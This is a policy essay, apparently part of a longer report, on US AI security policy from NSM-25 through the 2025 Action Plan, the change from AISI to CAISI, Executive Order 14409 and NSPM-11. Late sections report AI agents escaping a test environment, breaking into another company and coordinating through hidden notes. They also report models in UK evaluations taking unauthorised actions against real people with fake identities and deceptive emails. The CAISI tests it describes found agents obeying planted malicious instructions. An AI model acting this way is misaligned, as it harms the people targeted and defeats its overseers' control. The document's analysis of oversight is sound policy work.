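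The memorandum's classified annex covers sensitive matters, including countering adversaries' use of AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether its instructions strengthen or weaken the public ones. Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed account of how a model failed a bioweapons test could help an attacker. But that is a better reason to keep test results secret than to keep policy secret.

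A more serious weakness is that no company had to submit a model for testing. The best defence is that a president's memorandum can instruct federal agencies but can't create a licensing system for private companies, and Congress had not passed one. Biden's 2023 order had already gone further by requiring developers to report to the government, under a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. His administration used that power to get information but never to delay a release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

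Voluntary testing also gave AISI early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without a court fight. Companies might have shared less with an office that could punish them. ITI, a technology trade association, praised AISI's prominent role. Industry probably welcomed the office more readily because it could only advise, not stop a release.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks with deadlines for which AISI had full or partial responsibility, and warned that the institute "lacks significant funding and staff". He also found it unclear how work was divided between AISI and agencies such as the NSA. The November taskforce partly addressed this second problem, but AISI still needed money from Congress.

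The final criticism is that Biden justified safety by its value in the race with China. If testing is worthwhile because it helps the United States move faster, officials have little reason to defend a test that slows it down. However, section 3.3 also covers significant risks from misuse and accidents in their own right, and an argument about speed was probably the most likely to persuade generals and intelligence chiefs. Even so, the memorandum gives officials no instructions for a case in which a test shows that a model needs another six months of work and a Chinese competitor is three months behind.

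### The five questions

NSM-25 identifies catastrophic risks well. It lists biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and its term "system autonomy" covers part of the risk of losing control of AI. It also makes responsibility clear by assigning each danger to an office, usually with a deadline. The Chinese texts up to late 2026 name several of the same dangers, but none assigns a particular office to test for them.

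The memorandum placed duties on agencies, not companies, and gave nobody the power to stop a company from releasing a model. China's filing system, by contrast, includes a compulsory test that can keep a chatbot off the market, but the test does not mention weapons.

The memorandum's compulsory measures were mixed, since it gave agencies orders on both competition and testing. The administration's wider policy is more revealing. Since October 2022 it had barred American companies from selling advanced AI chips to China, which lost them a large market, so it was willing to impose heavy costs on its own industry to stay ahead of a rival. It treated dangerous models differently partly because existing law allowed export controls but gave it no equivalent power over those models. However, NSM-25 does not ask Congress for such a law.

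This supports the claim that Washington ranked catastrophic risk below competition even when it paid the most attention to that risk. The evidence would be stronger if the government had had to choose between the two. AISI found o1 roughly level with models already in use, so no published test forced that choice in Biden's last three months in office.

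## The US AI Action Plan of 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed one of his own, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. Trump left NSM-25 in force for almost another year, but the plan is a much better guide to what his administration wanted from AI.

AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 policy actions in the plan. The White House calls them recommendations, and most are for federal agencies, so a company that ignores the plan breaks no law. The plan is not itself an executive order, but three executive orders issued the same day gave legal force to parts of it. Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser, signed the plan, so agency heads had good reason to treat the recommendations as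 instructions.

### Dominance as a security need

The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compares the AI race to the space race and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

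Biden had also wanted the United States to lead, but he presented the lead partly as a way to protect safety, human rights and democratic norms. In Trump's plan, the referent object is the United States' lead over other countries, and the main threat is a rival overtaking it. Unlike NSM-25, the plan names China, and it has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

The White House also describes regulation as a threat at home. It warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy, and wants agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to limit AI funding for states whose own AI laws might make the money less effective. It also wants data centres to skip some environmental reviews. The security argument here mostly serves to remove existing rules, whereas under securitization theory one would expect a government that talks about survival to ask for new powers. One proposal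 does look like a classic emergency measure, that the Defense Department should sign agreements giving it priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, open models, research and the use of AI in government and the armed forces. The second, infrastructure, covers data centres, chip factories and the power grid. The third covers diplomacy and security, including exports of American AI to allies and tighter controls on selling chipmaking equipment to rivals. It ends with tests of dangerous models and biosecurity measures.

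### From AISI to CAISI

Seven weeks before the plan, the Commerce Department changed the office that would do most of this testing. Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

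The centre stayed inside NIST and remained the industry's main contact in government for testing. The statement gave it six tasks:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security;
- compare American and rival AI systems, and track the use of foreign ones;
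- look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems;
- develop tests together with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The first, second and fifth tasks are close to what AISI did under Biden. The third and fourth add a focus on China, and the last makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. That could be awkward if a foreign government wanted to restrict an American model for a reason that its own tests supported.

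CAISI is to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NSM-25 had also listed "system autonomy", which is no longer included. A small office has to choose, and in mid-2025 cyberattacks offered far more to measure than models acting against their developers' wishes. But loss of control may be hard to demonstrate until it has happened. The risk became easier to demonstrate after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, yet the list didn't change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page under its latest name, repeats the six tasks almost word for word.

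That name followed Trump's executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" across the government. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to comply, and *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. The renaming changed little about the centre's work.

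### What the plan kept from NSM-25

All but one of the main testing deadlines in NSM-25 had passed by the time the plan came out, and the White House did not set new ones.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | Action Plan (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of frontier models | AISI to test at least two before release, if companies agreed | CAISI to test "in partnership" with developers, with no number or date | Kept, but looser |
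| Cyber and nuclear tests | NSA and Energy Department to build classified tests by a fixed date | CAISI to work with agencies that have the expertise | Kept, without named offices or dates |
| Biological and chemical tests | A roadmap and pilot project for classified tests | Part of the general testing task | Less specific |
| Models acting on their own | On the list of tests | Not on the list | Dropped |
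| What happens to results | Agencies share them within 30 days, AISI advises developers, president receives annual findings | No such steps | Dropped |
| Guidance | For developers | For federal agencies that test AI for their own use | Redirected |
| Orders of synthetic DNA | Support for screening tools | Federally funded institutions must use suppliers that screen | Strengthened |
| Rivals' models | Intelligence on rivals' operations against American industry | Published tests for censorship, and checks for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |

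The White House also gave a different reason for testing. Under NSM-25, a test could show that an American model was dangerous and needed changes. In the plan, the White House argues that because America leads in AI, the risks in its models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This argument supports testing early, so that defenders have time to prepare, but it gives little reason to hold a model back, since adversaries are expected to build the same thing.

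The White House admits that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given answer. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings), control and robustness against attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Much of the research would be the same whatever the reason, because a method that lets a general trust a model could also help a laboratory notice that a model is deceiving its testers. The reason would matter more if the research showed that a model was unfit for use and commanders wanted it anyway.

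Biosecurity is the strongest part of the plan. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and an attacker could order pieces of a pathogen the same way. The White House wants every institution with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. It also wants the rule enforced, rather than relying on institutions to declare that they comply. Suppliers would share data on suspicious customers. The plan can't impose this by itself, because the agencies that fund research would have to write it into their funding conditions. An attacker with no federal grant could still find a careless supplier, though universities are big enough customers that many suppliers would probably start screening everyone. Unlike the plan's other items, this one burdens American science and has no obvious value in the race with China.

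The last piece is incident response, meaning what officials and companies do after something goes wrong. The plan would add AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents, create a centre for sharing information on AI threats to critical infrastructure, and have NIST and CAISI work on standards with industry. The aim is to keep services running when an AI system fails. Section 3.3 of NSM-25 was about finding dangers before release, so these measures are a useful addition, although the playbooks deal more with hacked or faulty systems than with a system that resists its operators.

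### What agencies had done by late 2026

Work on incident response moved slowly. In May 2026, ten months after the plan, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", for NIST and CAISI. On the same day, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) still described changes to NIST's main incident guide as potential. NIST held a workshop to help decide on new recommendations.

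NIST's work picked up later in the year. It lists key practices for incidents that happen while developers train or evaluate a model, which is when OpenAI's models escaped. It also lists a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its user, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Uplift is close to the "marginal risk" in AISI's draft guidelines of January 2025. Both documents are guidance that developers are not obliged to follow.

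Testing of American models is harder to judge. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The same outlet had reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to unreleased models. Testing may well have grown, then, while the public learned less about it. Without published reports, outsiders also cannot tell whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

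CAISI continued to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and these also included results for American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) compares a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with American ones on a test of writing software exploits. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

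The plan has not reached its goal for open models. The White House wanted the United States to have leading open models because they could become a global standard. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance the market demands.

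### Political content in the plan

The White House lists freedom from ideological bias among its principles for all three pillars and recommends three actions on it.

The plan recommends that federal agencies contract only with developers of large language models who ensure that their systems are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". One of the executive orders issued the same day as the plan, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, turned this into policy. It calls for models that answer factual questions truthfully and remain neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological dogma. The order covers only models that agencies buy, so companies can still sell other models to the public.

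The plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, so the change would not remove any legal duty. But many organisations use it as a checklist and could stop looking for problems it no longer lists.

The third recommendation is for CAISI to study how closely Chinese frontier models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results where appropriate.

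All three assume that a developer can slip its politics into a model without users noticing, which is a reasonable worry about any company or government. But it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. An official who considers a model's answer on climate change biased may be objecting to the facts. The White House asks for objective truth but does not explain who should settle disputes over it.

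### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

CAISI's first published evaluation under the plan came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

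The American models were more capable, most clearly in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best one solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

In its security tests, CAISI gave the models tasks as agents in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions along the way. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents running on the leading American models, and some sent phishing emails or stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

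For the political test, CAISI counted how often answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for American models.

A developer choosing a model should probably worry more about the 94% than the 12%. Lutnick concluded more broadly from the evaluation that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The office that chose the tests has an interest in that conclusion because its tasks include promoting American dominance, so readers have some reason to be wary of its choices.

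The later evaluations make outright bias look less likely, because they include results that don't favor American models. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the model about eight months behind the frontier, and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 report found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model.

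Speed was a bigger problem at first. A former State Department official recalled in Just Security in August 2026 that CAISI had tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. By July 2026 the centre was much faster. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out seven days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model, and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it.

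CAISI ran the political test on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, and reported that it agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's from September because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. The published reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not include this test. For GLM-5.2, CAISI instead tested whether the model answers sensitive biology questions, and found that it does so far more often than American models.

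By mid-2026, CAISI's published work on Chinese models was mostly about catastrophic misuse. CAISI could warn the public about Kimi K3, but no American office could stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

### A condition of purchase and a condition of release

China's regulators test whether a chatbot departs from the Party's positions. A Chinese company that passes this test in Chinese may do badly on CAISI's, which checks whether the chatbot repeats those positions. This could explain why Kimi K2 Thinking was much more censored in Chinese than in English.

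The American and Chinese rules are alike in that both treat the political content of a model's answers as the government's concern. Both also use broad terms that give officials a lot of discretion, "socialist core values" in China and "ideological bias" in the United States.

A chatbot that fails China's filing test can't reach the public, whereas an American company loses federal customers if officials consider its model biased, but can still sell to everyone else and criticise the decision in public. Unlike the Chinese standard, the American plan doesn't require models to refuse any political questions.

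A condition of purchase can still affect people outside the government. The federal government is a very large customer, and a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a special version for agencies. If that happened, officials would influence what the public reads without regulating it. This pressure would still be much weaker than a licensing requirement, because a company could give up the contracts.

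The White House used the government's buying power to require political neutrality in AI models, although it could also have used that power for safety. It could have told agencies to buy only from developers who let CAISI test whether their models help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This would have needed no new law, and companies could still have sold untested models elsewhere. The plan instead leaves those tests to voluntary partnerships. CAISI has since signed an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. These evaluations could become a similar safety requirement if the agencies choose to use them to test for dangerous capabilities.

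The White House also wanted to "mandate" that federal employees whose work could benefit from frontier models get access to them. Both this and the neutrality condition are more compulsory than anything the White House asked of developers in the plan about catastrophic risk.

### Whether the safety work survived

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation views the change favourably. He sees the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and takes this as a sign of bipartisan support. Much of what followed supports his view, as CAISI kept testing for biological and cyber dangers and published a good deal about them.

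Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the change of name as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". Lutnick's remarks a week before the announcement give this reading some support. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said companies would want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added, "we're not going to regulate it."

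MacKenzie describes the work and Carvao its purpose, so the two readings are compatible. Safety work seems to have survived in the plan mostly where it also helped in the race. Testing gives warning of what rivals will have, interpretability makes AI easier to use in war, and evaluations of Chinese models help American companies sell theirs. Work on models that act on their own had the least competitive value, and it disappeared from the list. DNA screening is the clear exception to this pattern, and incident response is a partial one.

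Like NSM-25, the plan gives no guidance for cases where the two aims conflict, and it gives no official the power to delay a release. It doesn't even call for CAISI to warn a developer whose unreleased model gives real help with a pathogen.

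## The US executive order and security memorandum of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find well-hidden software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of such flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company and the Trump administration first tried to restrict access to it, but experts soon realised that other developers, some of them Chinese, already had models with similar abilities or would have them soon.

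President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, largely to protect American computer systems from models of this kind. On 5 June he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. The 2025 Action Plan had asked CAISI to test models in partnership with developers but gave no procedure. The order gives one, but only for testing models' hacking ability.

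### Which models the order covers

The testing provisions of the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), apply to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The order gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring that ability and to set the threshold: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA's director decides which models count, after consulting other officials.

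NSM-25 required the NSA to report its test results to the civilian AI Safety Institute. Under Trump's order, the NSA makes the decision itself, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The public does not know the threshold, or which models pass it. Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published test tasks. But the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the evaluation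 standards. These centres take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

Much of the order is about defence. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies on protecting their systems. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Trump also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital could use such a model to find flaws in its software before a criminal does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises this view of AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

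### What happens before a release

A participating developer first asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access so that they can use the model to fix flaws in important systems before its public release.

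The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. The order does not set how long those partners must have the model before everyone else does. It also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer a single day.

No official can block the release of a new model. Trump specified that the testing section does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, it could try to persuade the developer to wait, but the developer could decline. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", without the firm duty to do so that NSM-25 had included.

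### The unpublished framework

The departments had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers. They met the deadline, according to a White House official quoted in The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

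The White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on the day of the meeting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. What outsiders know comes mostly from people familiar with the briefing and from press reports, which Nolan collected:

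- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but nobody has clearly defined either condition.
- Developers should submit a model when it is as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than an early version.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail.
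- During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models".

The last point is potentially the most important for loss of control. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff could use the model less while officials examine it. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which China's filing rules do not and American proposals often have not. But when a review starts shortly before launch, staff and automated agents may already have been using the model for months.

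Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. That is odd from a safety point of view, because early review is most useful for models that nobody can recall after release. Some people in the industry think the exemption helps smaller developers catch up, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

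Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order's text contradicts this, though a company that sells to the Pentagon might find it awkward to refuse a voluntary review. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the arrangement from the other side, arguing that the framework is the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering the public and can't work if only the companies have read it.

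No public evidence shows whether any company has used the finished framework. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for review in June, when the White House was pressing Meta to sign up. Those submissions show that the largest companies were willing to cooperate, but they came before the framework, so they show little about how the new procedure works.

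### The four pillars of NSPM-11

In NSPM-11 Trump blamed previous administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the military's adoption of AI, and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He replaced NSM-25 with a policy under four headings:

1. Adoption. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
2. Adaptation. Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, large and small, and build their own where commercial products don't meet their needs.
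3. Assurance. The AI that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate lawfully.
4. Accountability. Commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use AI. Agencies may not use it to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance.

The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Both are close to what AI safety researchers want, and an AI system that worked against its operators and resisted correction would have neither property. Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on these properties.

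Steerability protects a commander from a disobedient system, but a perfectly steerable system would also pursue a bad objective if the commander gave it one. To guard against that, the memorandum relies on the law and on holding commanders responsible.

Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government depends on a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum's answer is to adopt AI quickly while building the means to test it, with a standard that agencies can write into contracts. He contrasts this with Biden's voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. The memorandum is an improvement in that agencies must now test the AI they buy. But its tests would not cover a very dangerous model that a company developed and never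 sold to the military.

### Suppliers that limit or change their products

Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models.

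The military has good reason to want the rule. A supplier that could switch off a targeting or logistics system during a battle would have enormous power over the outcome, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into the supplier might gain the same power. But the rule also applies to a developer acting for safety reasons. If a company learned that a model it had supplied to the army was deceiving its operators, it could warn the army but could not retrain or withdraw the model on its own authority, so the army would have to recognise the problem in a system it didn't build.

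Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars, as far as the law allows. The duty extends to subcontractors. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists it among the tasks due in 90 days, but the memorandum sets no date and does not define how many incidents make a pattern. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the government to turn the four pillars into contract requirements, which might make the standard clearer.

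An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for instance to keep sharing threat intelligence with a company, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. These exceptions let an agency keep a supplier that breaks with the government's AI policy, whereas the one-year waivers in Biden's framework let an agency skip safeguards.

### Autonomous weapons and the other deadlines

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, assigns senior officials to oversee how the armed forces develop, test, field and use them. The Biden administration last revised it in January 2023. Trump ordered a new version that would respect the chain of command, fit the four pillars and be reviewed every year.

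He did not specify what should change. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, thought an update was sensible and already likely, given how fast the technology had moved, but said its contents were unknown. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update, because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried, and in a letter of 12 June (Gallego, 2026) he asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little even about how it applies the existing directive.

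The revision was one of many tasks in the memorandum. These were the ones with the most bearing on safety:

| Due (2026) | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Revise Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | No office named |
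| 3 September | Plan for computing power, including a range for testing AI | White House science adviser and budget office |
| 3 October | Form partnerships to protect American models from theft and copying | War and Energy departments, intelligence director and NSA |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and baseline security | Intelligence director, War Department and NSA |
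| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Intelligence director and War Department, through the NSA |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the agencies carried out their other tasks, because the annex is secret and the White House reviews the risk strategy and testing methods before anyone decides whether to publish them. The partnerships are partly a response to "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the White House accused Chinese laboratories in April of sending American models millions of queries for this purpose.

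Work on using autonomous weapons has been much more visible. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the project's leaders wrote that if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This is close to what securitization theorists call an exceptional measure, since officials are planning how to proceed if the ordinary process fails.

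Some senators want to limit this freedom through the annual defence bill. A version of the bill would put some of the existing directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The bill also calls for human judgement but doesn't explain what that involves. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the Pentagon had already moved to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, so the content of the law now matters more.

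### Loss of control as a public danger

Neither text names loss of control as a danger to the public. The order is about people who use AI to attack computers. The memorandum, NSPM-11, is about keeping the government's own AI under the control of its military commanders. Trump's stated aim in the memorandum is a lasting advantage over all adversaries "while safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". The referent object, meaning what is to be protected, is American computer systems and the AI industry in the order and the armed forces' freedom to act in the memorandum.

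The omission became harder to defend during the summer. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced their models' break-in at another company to early May. Nolan reports that agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They eventually used it to share partial exploits and assign work.

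The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards, so ordinary users were unlikely to see this behaviour, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

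The NSA's benchmarks would probably flag models this good at hacking. But they measure what a model can do when a tester asks, and the problem in these cases was that the models acted without being asked. The White House finished its framework weeks after the OpenAI incident, so the unpublished text may address this. The order's criminal provisions would not help much either, because they direct prosecutors towards people who use AI to break into systems, and a company whose agent escapes during a test may not have meant to break into anything.

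The order does well on one of the five questions, since it makes a named official, the NSA's director, responsible for deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities. It does badly on whether the duties bind companies and whether anyone can stop a model. The answer is clearest on the last question, which is what the government makes compulsory instead. Within four days, Trump let developers decide whether the government could examine a model that might attack the public, and required agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly resisted the government's policy on military AI. As in the Action Plan, he did not use the government's buying power to make companies submit models for testing.

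The national security label changed how the government works, mainly by making it more secretive. Officials now have a classified benchmark, an unpublished framework and a classified annex, but no new power over a company that wants to release a dangerous model.

### More caution or fewer guardrails

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), written for the Arms Control Association, argues that the administration moved from a hands-off policy to a "more cautious, custodial stance". Klare points to the review of frontier models, the demand for rigorous testing of military AI, the ban on unlawful surveillance and the power to end contracts. He attributes the change to models that evaded their guardrails, to the dispute with Anthropic and to Mythos.

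The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticises the memorandum, NSPM-11, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for having no equivalent of the prohibitions and safeguards in Biden's framework. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, when these protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

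Klare is right about the order, which gives the government a procedure, missing from the Action Plan, for examining the most capable hacking models before they spread. He is less convincing on the memorandum. Ending contracts restrains companies, including any that lose their contracts for insisting on limits, but not the government. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law unless agencies enforce it more strictly.

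EPIC describes the loss of the 2024 rules accurately. Some of those rules, notably the ones on nuclear decisions and self-spreading malicious software, mattered for catastrophic risk as well as civil liberties, though other policies may still cover the nuclear case. Trump cancelled the rules immediately and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, modelled where appropriate on the rules for civilian agencies, so the guardrails could partly return.

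Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum, because both administrations wanted to hold human commanders responsible for AI. His main doubt is whether this White House will respect its own written limits. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* is also favourable. Rocco wrote it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objected to the secret framework two months later. The administration became more cautious about what outsiders might do with powerful models and about its dependence on suppliers, but loosened the rules on its own use of AI.

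### Three proposals in Congress

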